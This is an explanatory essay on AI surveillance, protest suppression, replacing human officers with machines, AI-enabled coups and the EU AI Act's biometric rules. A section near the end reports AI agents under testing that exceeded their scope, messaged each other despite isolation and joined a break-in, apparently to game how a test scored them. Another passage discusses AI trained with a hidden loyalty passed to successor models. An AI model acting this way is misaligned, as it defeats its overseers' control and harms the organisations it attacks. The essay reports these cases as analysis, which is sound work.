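Caplan acknowledges that his 5 per cent is a guess. It works out at about half a per cent per century if the risk is constant. Even a guess helps to set out the comparison we would have to make. Let *p* be the chance of devastation without mass surveillance, *r* the share of that risk that surveillance would remove, and *t* the chance of lasting tyranny that it would add. If devastation and lasting tyranny are equally bad, surveillance is worth it only if *pr* is greater than *t*. With *p* at 10 per cent and *r* at one half, surveillance would have to add less than 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Nobody can estimate any of these numbers well, and small changes to them can reverse the answer.

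One of Bostrom's defenders makes a fair reply in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his argument. Bostrom says only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us a reason for more surveillance, that the strength of this reason depends roughly on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and that other reasons may outweigh it. Read that way, the argument is sound but modest. It does not help a government justify using cameras to police shoplifting, vandalism or uncovered hair, because none of those could end civilisation.

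### Testing a drone curfew

Human rights law has a method for these more ordinary cases, the proportionality test. A restriction must first have a basis in law. Courts then ask four things about it:

1. Does it pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or health?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it can actually help to achieve that aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive do the job about as well?
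4. Is the benefit large enough to justify the harm to people's rights?

Suppose several teenagers have been shot at night in a city, and the council bans under-18s from the streets between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. for the summer. Police drones with heat-sensing cameras patrol the city, and operators use loudspeakers to tell young people to go home.

The curfew's aim is clearly legitimate, but its suitability is in doubt. David Wilson and colleagues (2016) reviewed 12 studies of American youth curfews and found no sign that they reduced crime, possibly because curfews also empty the streets of people who would deter or report it. The council could reply that those curfews failed because officers seldom enforced them and that drones would change this. It might be right, but nobody has tested it. The curfew could still pass the suitability test, because many courts require only some plausible link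 between a measure and its aim.

The city would have more trouble showing that the patrols are necessary. Many randomised trials support concentrating officers in the few streets where most shootings happen, and this approach leaves teenagers elsewhere free to walk home from work. The city could also fly drones only in response to reports of gunfire. To defend the patrols, it would have to show that these options had failed or would fail, and a shortage of officers might be part of that case. Cost is relevant, but a lower cost alone doesn't make a measure necessary.

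The harms also seem to outweigh the benefit, since the city can only hope that shootings will fall. A heat camera can't tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so the drones would disturb many adults who have every right to be out. Police could fix that by adding facial recognition or making everyone carry proof of age, but either would make the measure more intrusive. A girl walking to a night shift, or away from a violent father, can explain herself much more easily to an officer than to a loudspeaker.

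The same drones could easily pass the test in a different emergency. If a wildfire were approaching the city and the council ordered everyone out of three streets for two days, the drones could warn people faster than officers going door to door. The danger would be obvious, and the order would end when the fire did.

The test also has weaknesses. Courts often defer to governments on security, as Posner and Vermeule think they should, and they tend to judge one measure at a time. A plate reader, a drone and a face database might each pass the test, even though together they let the police follow anyone across a city.

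## Do these systems help governments suppress opposition?

Software that tracks criminal suspects across a city can also track protest organisers. Officials in Henan used health codes to keep angry bank customers from protesting, and Moscow's police reportedly used face recognition in the metro to detain protesters. These cases show that governments use such systems against opponents, but not that the systems reduce protest. To show that, researchers have to estimate how much protest there would have been without the systems, and the best attempts to do so come from China.

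### Buying face recognition after unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese local governments' purchases of face recognition. They drew 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a project whose software logs events from news reports around the world. They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified about 28,000 that police and other security bodies had signed with face-recognition companies.

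The researchers compared prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and the counties around it. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), its security agencies increased their purchases of face recognition software by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to it. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

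This could still be a coincidence. A fast-growing city might have more disputes over land and also more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that had nothing to do with a city's budget or plans. Suppose protests are breaking out across China, and a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one city while people in a dry city go out. If purchases then rise more in the dry city, the unrest is the likely reason. The researchers used a statistical program to choose the combinations of 18 local weather measures that best predicted unrest. With this method, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

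Weather could also affect purchases in other ways, for example if floods reduced a city's tax revenue. But the result hardly changed when the researchers allowed for local income and government revenue.

### Did the purchases reduce later unrest?

Whether these systems help governments suppress opposition is harder to establish. The places with the most unrest buy the most face recognition software, so a simple comparison could make the software look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest occurred because of protest-friendly weather in prefectures that had already bought a lot of the software and in prefectures that had bought little.

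They found that each extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise bring 20 extra incidents would bring 15. Where security agencies had bought both face recognition and cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because nobody can watch them all.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error in the main calculation that runs from almost no reduction to about a half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and public banks reduced unrest only about a fifth as much, and that small effect could be chance. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because modern, well-run cities are calmer. The researchers also checked police hiring and local leaders' promotion prospects, and neither explained the result. But a prefecture that buys a lot of face recognition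 may also recruit more informers or put pressure on employers, and neither would appear in the contracts.

Beraja says in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the technology seems to be effective in "chilling unrest". Fear may explain the figures, but they would look the same if police had used the software to detain the organisers beforehand, without anyone becoming more afraid.

### Counting protests from the news

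Only about a quarter of the incidents in the data are protests. The rest are demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The data include only around 1,300 incidents a year, whereas the sociologist Sun Liping estimated that China had 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. The definitions differ, but news reports evidently miss most local protests.

An incomplete count of protests can still show a trend if it always misses the same share. But police who buy face recognition may also get better at deleting posts and scaring off reporters. If a quarter of the reports disappeared, the data would look the same as if there had been a quarter fewer protests.

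Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that such news may even help the central government monitor local officials. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, and similar counts in reports from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. These are good answers to the worry about national censorship, but they are less convincing about the possibility that a local police chief who has just bought better tools might want to hide a protest from his superiors.

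Protesters can also travel. If people in a heavily watched city take their complaint to Beijing, protests fall in their city but not nationally, and a comparison between cities would overstate the effect of surveillance. Cameras in one city may also frighten people in the next out of protesting, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

### What the suppliers gained

Repression often reduces economic growth, but in this case the companies that supplied the police benefited. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security agency just after a quarter of above-average unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to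 start exporting, a big change in an industry where hardly any firms export.

Companies that won police contracts had not been growing faster beforehand, and they later did better than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places. This suggests that their success wasn't simply a result of better companies winning more contracts. One likely reason for it is that police contracts give companies access to the large amounts of data they need to train their software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that unrest leads to purchases, which lead to better software, which makes the next purchase more useful to the police. They don't claim that this cycle must continue, since a government that can seize a successful company may scare off investors.

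### More arrests and fewer public services

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examines how a government's other policies change once it can identify its opponents. A dictator usually doesn't know who they are, because people who fear punishment hide their views. In a county of 500,000 people, for example, 50 might be willing and able to organise a protest. Officials who can't identify those 50 can spend money on schools and pensions so that fewer people will want to join in, but arresting the 50 is cheaper if software can identify them.

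Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police data system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities buys a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

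About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the system by 2005 and some 280 had not, so Xu could compare how spending changed in the two groups. Because he compared changes rather than levels, a county that had always been strict does not distort the result. For the cameras, he used 660 pilot counties that got them in three waves between 2008 and 2012, and a list of 4,531 political detentions.

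In counties with the new systems, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose, and the authorities detained more activists. Spending on welfare and farming fell, as did the provision of other public goods. If this is right, digital surveillance also harms people who would never have protested, because their government has less reason to keep them content.

Both of Xu's measures of repression have flaws, and neither shows that fewer protests took place. Police budgets also cover ordinary crime, and the list of prisoners, which a US congressional commission compiles with the help of human rights groups, is incomplete. The ministry had given the 40 early prefectures awards for good work, so they may already have been more committed to policing. However, past political arrests did not predict which counties became camera pilots, and Xu got similar results with other statistical methods. The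 police spending figures end in 2007, before face recognition was in wide use, so they don't necessarily contradict the later finding that police departments hired fewer people.

### Chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people change lawful behaviour because somebody may be watching. They might skip a legal demonstration or avoid reading about a sensitive subject. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, the legal scholar Jon Penney identifies four things that strengthen the effect: surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. A police text message that addresses someone by name is therefore more frightening than a sign about cameras. People who don't know exactly what is forbidden also tend to avoid things that are allowed.

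The essay adds that chilling effects can stop a society from changing its mind. Same-sex relationships became legal in many countries partly because people had them while they were still illegal, and others came to see that these relationships did no harm. This account of how some laws change is plausible but would be very hard to test.

Some chilling effects have been easier to measure. In an earlier study, Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, although reading them remained legal. But interest in terrorism can fade for other reasons, and avoiding an article is a much smaller decision than staying away from a march.

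Later work by Xu provides the strongest direct evidence on political participation. In an experiment described in an abstract in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), both digital and in-person surveillance deterred people from taking part in politics. Xu checked the result against a nationally representative survey and the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. He also argues that digital surveillance can spread quickly because people barely notice it and so don't resist it.

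The effect of surveillance on everyday obedience may wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow routine rules more carefully, but that they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. This is plausible for jaywalking, because people soon learn whether anyone gets punished. It may be less true of protest, because few people are willing to risk punishment to find out.

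All of this research is difficult because people who wanted to march but stayed home leave no record of it. Researchers can ask them, but the most frightened may lie to an interviewer. Experiments avoid some of this problem by showing people different information about surveillance and comparing their answers, but what people say about a hypothetical protest may differ from what they would do. And if everyone in a country already feels watched, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

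### What East Germany's informers left behind

The effects of surveillance can outlast the government that carried it out. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more than 170,000 informers in the late 1980s in a country of about 16 million people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) examines how places that had more informers fared after German reunification in 1990.

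Lichter and colleagues found that in areas where the Stasi had more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification. They also earned less, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. This seems reasonable, since it is hard to start a business or borrow from a friend where friends used to report on each other. The Stasi might have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or discontented, so the researchers compared neighbouring areas on either side of a district border, which were much alike except that their district offices recruited at different rates.

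Cameras might do less damage of this kind, because they don't require neighbours to inform on each other. But China still uses informers as well as software. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers and spies have done more than cameras or AI to help Beijing suppress dissent.

### The protests of November 2022

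By late 2022, China had hundreds of millions of cameras as well as its health codes. On 24 November, a fire in a high-rise in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed lockdown measures had contributed to the deaths. Thousands protested, holding up blank sheets of paper. Some of them were in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from Urumqi. Weber says these were probably the largest anti-government demonstrations since 1989.

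The protests against China's COVID-19 restrictions show that mass protest is still possible under these systems. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that surveillance makes organising harder but doesn't remove people's reasons to protest. Everyone in China had experienced the restrictions, so people could act at the same time with little organisation, and systems that look for organisers are much less useful against a crowd without them.

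The technology was more useful to the police afterwards. Some participants told reporters that officers had phoned them because their phones had been near a protest. The demonstrations soon stopped, but the government also dropped most health code checks within two weeks. Police pressure and this concession probably both helped end the protests, and it's hard to say which mattered more.

Carrozza and colleagues also point out that incidents of dissent are still rising in the China Dissent Monitor, a count that the American group Freedom House started in 2022, so surveillance is probably not close to eliminating protest. Surveillance may still be having an effect, because the number might have risen faster without it. Part of the rise may also come from a new monitoring project getting better at finding incidents.

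### What rulers stop hearing

Surveillance can also make a ruler less informed. Suppose 1,000 people in a city are angry about a policy and 300 of them say so online. If police arrest a few and the number posting criticism falls to 50, officials may think the problem has nearly gone away, even though all 1,000 are still angry. Officials could use cameras and phone records to see where those people went, but not to learn what they thought.

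Xu accepts that arrests could, in the long run, make it harder for a dictator to learn what people think. He thinks governments can limit the damage by keeping repression quiet, so that fewer people feel a need to hide their views. But quiet repression deters fewer people, so a government has to accept weaker deterrence to get better information. Carrozza and colleagues add that people who know they are under surveillance may lose trust in the state, which could make them more willing to protest.

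Weber points out that local Chinese officials often play down riots and accidents in their reports, and that live video lets national leaders see these events for themselves. Video helps with events that have already begun, but is less useful for judging whether people will put up with another month of lockdown.

### The cyclists of Kaifeng

Weber argues more broadly that human unpredictability will keep defeating attempts at full control. In his best example, which has nothing to do with politics, students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng in 2024 to eat dumplings. Tens of thousands of them eventually took part. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but their popularity still came as a surprise. Officials abruptly shut the rides down in early November, when bicycles were blocking the highway.

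The story supports only part of the argument. It shows that either software failed to predict a craze or officials ignored the signs, and that a very large crowd can gather in a closely watched province. But the authorities stopped the rides once they decided to. A government doesn't need to predict every crowd if it can break crowds up quickly. Many of the cyclists were also waving the national flag, so nobody had much reason to resist.

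Weber's argument is stronger when he writes about mistakes by people in power. Better cameras would not have made the zero-COVID policy popular. He predicts that if the Communist Party failed to deliver prosperity, no number of robots and drones could contain the unrest, but this hasn't been tested in China.

### Deterring protest and staying in power

There is fairly good evidence that these systems deter some protest. *AI-tocracy* and Xu's experiment use very different methods and reach the same conclusion, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect matters to the officials who buy the systems, since a county leader's promotion depends partly on preventing unrest.

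The evidence that the systems keep governments in power is much weaker. Most local protests in China are about things like unpaid wages, land or pollution, and a government can survive many of them. Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Weber cites research showing that regimes that rely on digital repression last longer than others. But rich, well-organised governments are more likely both to last and to be able to afford the technology, so the repression may not be why these regimes last longer.

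A government can also fall through a coup, a lost war or an economic collapse, or because its own forces won't act. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The Stasi knew the march was coming, and thousands of police and soldiers were waiting nearby, but they did not attack the crowd. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

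## How could replacing officers with AI concentrate power?

The police and soldiers near the Leipzig march had enough weapons to break it up, but a government that wants to crush a protest also needs people willing to do it. Many writers on AI and power start from the idea that rulers need many people to coerce a population, that those people can refuse, and that replacing them with machines would remove the chance of refusal. If that is right, a government could become much more dangerous to its citizens without changing any laws.

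Replacing officers with AI could also concentrate power in a town or county. Tokson points out that a commander with an automated force has to win over fewer officers, and that powerful American sheriffs have a long history of corruption even with human deputies around them.

### How many people coercion takes

By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators (informers), according to BStU, the agency that kept its files. In a country of 16 million, that was one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one employee or informer for every 57. Lower counts of informers probably leave out some branches. About 173,000 of the 189,000 worked for the counter-intelligence units, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the files.

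These figures don't include the ordinary police, the border guards or the army. Much of the Stasi's work consisted of opening letters, listening to conversations and writing reports, and software can now do a good deal of that. Arresting people and holding back crowds are much harder to automate.

### Do they refuse?

Human officers mostly don't restrain the government they work for. The Stasi's staff served the East German government for nearly 40 years, and its size did more to frighten East Germans than to protect them. Officers' refusal to obey matters mainly in a crisis, when an order is unusual and nobody knows who will soon be in charge. On the night of 9 November 1989, a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin after a confused announcement about travel. Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer on duty, couldn't get a clear instruction from his superiors, so he opened the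 barrier.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). About half of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, twice the rate of the violent ones. Non-violent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Some of the link between defections and success may be reverse causation, since soldiers have good reason to desert a government that is already losing.

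When an officer refuses an order, a ruler can also look for someone more obedient. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army replaced him, and in June it cleared the streets and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Refusing orders does not always help democracy. When right-wing troops marched into Berlin in March 1920, the German army declined to defend the elected government, which fled. The coup collapsed within days because workers went on strike and civil servants wouldn't carry out the new rulers' orders. An army of machines that reliably followed the constitution might have stopped the coup sooner, but the plotters could have kept the ministries running with machines that reliably followed their orders.

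Officials can also resist without openly rebelling. Some in Xinjiang typed into the police app that a missing villager had been working in the fields, which probably kept some people out of the camps. Other people leaked the files that show how the camps worked. Tokson notes that full automation would remove potential whistleblowers along with the officers who hesitate.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, saying he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Yoon sent soldiers to the Assembly building.

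Staff barricaded the doors, and lawmakers climbed fences to get in. Tokson describes an opposition spokeswoman who grabbed a soldier's rifle. The soldier pulled it back and pointed it at her, but he backed down after she asked if he wasn't ashamed. The troops never fired on the unarmed people in their way. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

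Senior officers held back too. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, which he did not do. A colonel in the capital's defence command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. The Constitutional Court didn't believe him and removed him from office in April 2025. It said the Assembly had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

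It's hard to say how much the soldiers' restraint mattered compared with the barricades and the crowd outside, but the barricades would not have held for long against troops willing to shoot. The soldiers also obeyed some of their orders by flying in, breaking windows and entering the building, but they stopped short of violence.

### An invented calculation

Suppose a president has 100 officers and needs at least 70 of them to carry out an unlawful order. Each officer independently obeys with a probability of 0.6. On average 60 will obey, and the order succeeds only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

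Now the president replaces *m* officers with machines that always obey. The president then needs only 70 − *m* of the remaining 100 − *m* people to carry out the order.

| Machines | Officers left | Officers who must obey | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 37% |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 73% |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | over 99.99% |

With 60 machines, the order fails less than twice in a million attempts. But most of the change has happened by the time there are 30, when people still make up more than two-thirds of the force. A government could therefore greatly reduce the risk of refusal without replacing most of its officers.

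Real officers talk to each other and watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent. Suppose each officer obeys with probability 0.8 on the half of days when the mood favours the president, and with probability 0.4 on the rest. The average is still 0.6, but with no machines the order now succeeds about 50 per cent of the time instead of 2.5 per cent. Human refusal is therefore a weaker check than it would be if officers decided independently, but 60 machines still remove nearly all of it, raising the order's chance of success to about 99 per cent.

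The result is different if the officers act together, so that either all of them obey (with a probability of 0.6) or none do. The order then succeeds 60 per cent of the time, whether the ruler has no machines or 60. Machines make no difference until there are 70 of them, enough to carry out the order without any officers, so a united force keeps its power to block the order until then.

The calculation probably understates the danger in one respect. It assumes that the 40 remaining officers are as likely to refuse as the original 100, but a president who needs only 10 people can choose the most loyal. But it also leaves out everyone else who can get in the way, including the technicians who maintain the machines.

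### Coups with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines how one person or a small group could seize a state. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that some needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Someone planning a coup might therefore need to control only a fraction of a country's military machines.

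One danger is that military AI could be openly loyal to a leader. A president is often the formal head of the armed forces, so it would seem natural to design the AI to follow the president's orders. The designers might also tell it to obey the law without specifying what it should do when an order and the law conflict. The AI would then have to resolve immediately the kind of conflict that courts and parliaments argue about for months.

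An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have the company's AI systems build a successor with a hidden allegiance to him, and that successor might pass the allegiance on to later versions, including ones the army buys. Forethought says people can already train AI to deceive its users, but that as of April 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover.

A small group might instead keep the most capable AI for itself. It could then use the AI to hack and take control of other people's machines, or to design weapons in secret. This wouldn't require the army to have bought machines from the group, although the group could hack the army's machines only if the army had some.

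Each of these scenarios requires several safeguards to fail at once. Armies test what they buy, and rival companies and officials have strong reasons to expose a plot. Forethought replies that a war or another crisis could lead armies to rush the testing, and that if one company gets far enough ahead, nobody else may be competent to check its work. This is reasonable, but it means the danger depends heavily on one developer having a large lead.

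### Drift without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if nobody plans it. On its account, governments have mostly served people because they needed workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. A government also can't treat the population too badly if its police come from that population.

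If AI does more of the work, more of the tax revenue will come from AI companies and less from wages. If it also does more of the policing, the government has less reason to worry about what officers and their families think. This can happen without anyone giving an unlawful order. Each ministry automates because it is cheaper or because a rival country has done so. Elections continue, but politicians have less to lose by ignoring voters.

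Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that get much of their revenue from oil and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison is partly right, but Norway has a great deal of oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so strong institutions may survive a loss of dependence on taxpayers, at least if they are in place first. Norway still needs human police officers, though, so we can't infer from its example what happens when a government no longer depends on them either.

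Xu's study of China's Golden Shield is a small piece of evidence for part of the argument, because welfare spending fell where digital surveillance was introduced. But police spending rose in the same places, so the study isn't evidence that governments have stopped needing officers.

### Drone swarms and lists of dissenters

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei argues that autocracies today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that governments with powerful AI would not have this limit. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

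He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen. He also expects that AI could read everyone's communications and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. Such surveillance would make refusal rarer as well as less important, because the government could identify a wavering colonel before he had a chance to disobey.

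Amodei worries most about China's Communist Party, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. In democracies, he fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". He still wants democracies to have powerful military AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it, but he opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Anthropic has since clashed with the Pentagon over limits on its models. The company sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and would benefit from the restrictions on China's chip supply that he recommends. These interests are a reason to examine his remedies carefully, but not to dismiss his warning.

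The three accounts imply different precautions. Forethought wants rules that stop any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Those rules would not help much against the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which control might remain divided among officials who all need the public less and less. Amodei's main example is a government that already has nearly complete power and wants to keep it, so there may be no coup for such rules to prevent.

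### Machines still need people

A government that replaced its officers with drones would depend less on officers and more on engineers, suppliers and power stations. Drones need batteries, spare parts, a radio link and people to repair them. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, whose drones many American police forces use, and the company had to ration customers to one battery per drone.

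There are fewer engineers than officers, so a ruler has fewer people to win over, but each engineer is harder to replace. Their refusal also takes longer to have an effect. If 1 per cent of a fleet breaks down every day and nobody repairs anything, half of it will still be flying after 69 days. Yoon's attempt to impose martial law was over in six hours. A strike by mechanics would come too late to stop a quick seizure of power, but it could make confining a city for a year very difficult.

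Forethought responds that AI will eventually be able to run the factories and do the repairs as well. That would remove the engineers' power too, but it would require robots that can do nearly every kind of physical work.

The number of pilots is a more immediate limit. American police with the most permissive waivers can fly four drones per pilot. At that ratio, following every resident of a city of 10 million with one drone each would take 2.5 million pilots at any one time. If one person could supervise 10,000 drones, 1,000 people would be enough. Amodei's swarm depends at least as much on software that needs almost no supervision as on cheap drones.

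### Machines may not obey

The calculation assumed that machines always follow instructions, but AI systems have repeatedly gone beyond theirs in 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

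This should worry a ruler, because a force that exceeds its orders may be as dangerous to its commander as to the crowd. The number of agents that acted together also matters, because copies of the same model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas people who disobey usually have their own reasons. In the invented example, if there is a 5 per cent chance that all 60 machines fail at once, the order succeeds about 95 per cent of the time, because the 40 people are too few to carry it out alone.

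But disobedience caused by a malfunction would do little to protect the public. METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would score them, so they were pursuing a goal too hard rather than objecting to it. A machine with the same fault, told to clear a square by midnight, might use more force than its orders allowed, whereas the soldiers in Seoul used less. Designers could try to build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but ordinary malfunctions are not a reliable substitute.

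### What exists now

Governments can already use software to do most of the work of watching and sorting people. AI can also break into computers. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview upended the world's cybersecurity.

Automation of physical enforcement is further behind. China has police robots, but no police force has a machine that can do everything a riot officer does. In January 2026 Amodei described the drones in Ukraine as not yet fully autonomous, and in the later essay he says that an automated drone army sounds like science fiction today. Forethought says that all three dangers it describes depend on AI much more advanced than existed in April 2025, but that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

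Long experience supports the claim that rulers need people to carry out their orders, and a fair number of well-documented cases show that people sometimes refuse. The claim that machines will replace these people is a forecast, and it is much stronger for those who read reports and watch screens than for officers who confront crowds.

### How it could happen lawfully

A government could end up with officers that can't refuse orders without ever announcing that it wanted them. For example, a city police force of 1,000 that can't find enough recruits might buy drones to answer emergency calls, and the drones might work well. After a riot, the council might let them order crowds to disperse. A year later, it might let them photograph anyone who doesn't leave, so that software can issue fines. Each decision has a sensible safety mandate, and powers granted in an emergency often remain after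 it ends.

Meanwhile, the force stops replacing officers who leave, much as Chinese police departments cut their hiring after buying face recognition. If 4 per cent leave each year, the force loses about 30 per cent of its officers in nine years without sacking anyone. In the invented calculation, replacing that share with obedient machines raised the president's chance of success from 2.5 to 73 per cent. This would happen without anyone on the council voting for it or even discussing it. It does require machines that take over the officers' work, including the use of force. If the drones only free officers for other tasks and the force stays the same size, the officers can still refuse orders.

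Forethought warns that a pandemic, a natural disaster or political unrest might lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight from the legislature. It also points out that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. AI could remove that limit without any change in the law. Tokson gives the example of American police, who may arrest people even for minor offences. If cameras caught everyone who jaywalked or drove slightly too fast, the police would have grounds to arrest almost anybody and could choose whom.

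### Signs to look for

Some of the changes that would concentrate power are visible from outside, at least in countries with public budgets and a free press:

- The number of machines per supervisor rises, and the number of officers falls.
- Machines that use force take orders directly from a leader's office and bypass the normal chain of command.
- Reviewers almost never overrule the software, and managers penalise those who do.
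- Police gain routine access to welfare, tax or health records that other agencies collected.
- One company supplies most of the systems and also checks them.
- A leader automates bodies that are supposed to restrain the executive, such as an electoral commission.
- Outside auditors lose access, or an emergency deployment has no end date.

Several of these reverse Forethought's recommendations, and others come from the enabling features that Sania and colleagues list, such as human review that exists only on paper. Most also have innocent explanations. A police force may shrink because the city is short of money, and a town may use one supplier because it is cheaper. A combination is more worrying, especially if fewer people come to control machines that can use force while outsiders lose the ability to inspect the machines.

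The most useful figure would be the number of people whose cooperation a government would need to turn its forces on its own parliament. No government publishes this, but legislators could ask for it whenever a police force or an army wants to buy autonomous machines. In Seoul, the attempt required generals, colonels, helicopter crews and hundreds of soldiers, and enough of them held back for the vote to go ahead.

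## What limits have courts and legislatures set?

South Korea's constitution gave lawmakers the power to end martial law with one vote. Few countries have equally specific rules for police software. Some of the most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 5 has applied since February 2025.

### The EU's rule on live facial recognition

Article 5 forbids police to use "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. This means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features while they are still there, so it would cover the Met's vans if Britain were in the EU. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a general ban with three narrow exceptions:

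- Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction or trafficking.
- They may try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack.
- They may look for a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or rape. The online edition of the Act by INNOQ, a software consultancy, adds that the crime must carry at least four years in prison.

A country may allow all three exceptions, some of them or none, and each applies only after the country passes its own law allowing it. Police must then assess the likely effect on people's rights, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours, as *Prohibited AI Practices* explains. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the results.

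If a man misses a court date for shoplifting in London, the Met can put him on its facial recognition watchlist. Police in an EU city could not use live facial recognition to find him, even with a judge's approval, because shoplifting is not on the EU's list of serious crimes. Judges there approve searches for particular people, so a general watchlist of 18,000 names would also be hard to justify.

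The ban covers only the use of such systems, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so a company may still build one and a city may still install it. It also covers only live searches. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts these with later searches of recordings, which the Act treats as "high-risk" but allows.

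Duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs, testing for accuracy and getting approval for many searches of recordings, were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban on live use stayed in place because the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until December 2027, a police force that searches recorded footage of a crowd therefore has to follow data protection law but not most of the AI Act.

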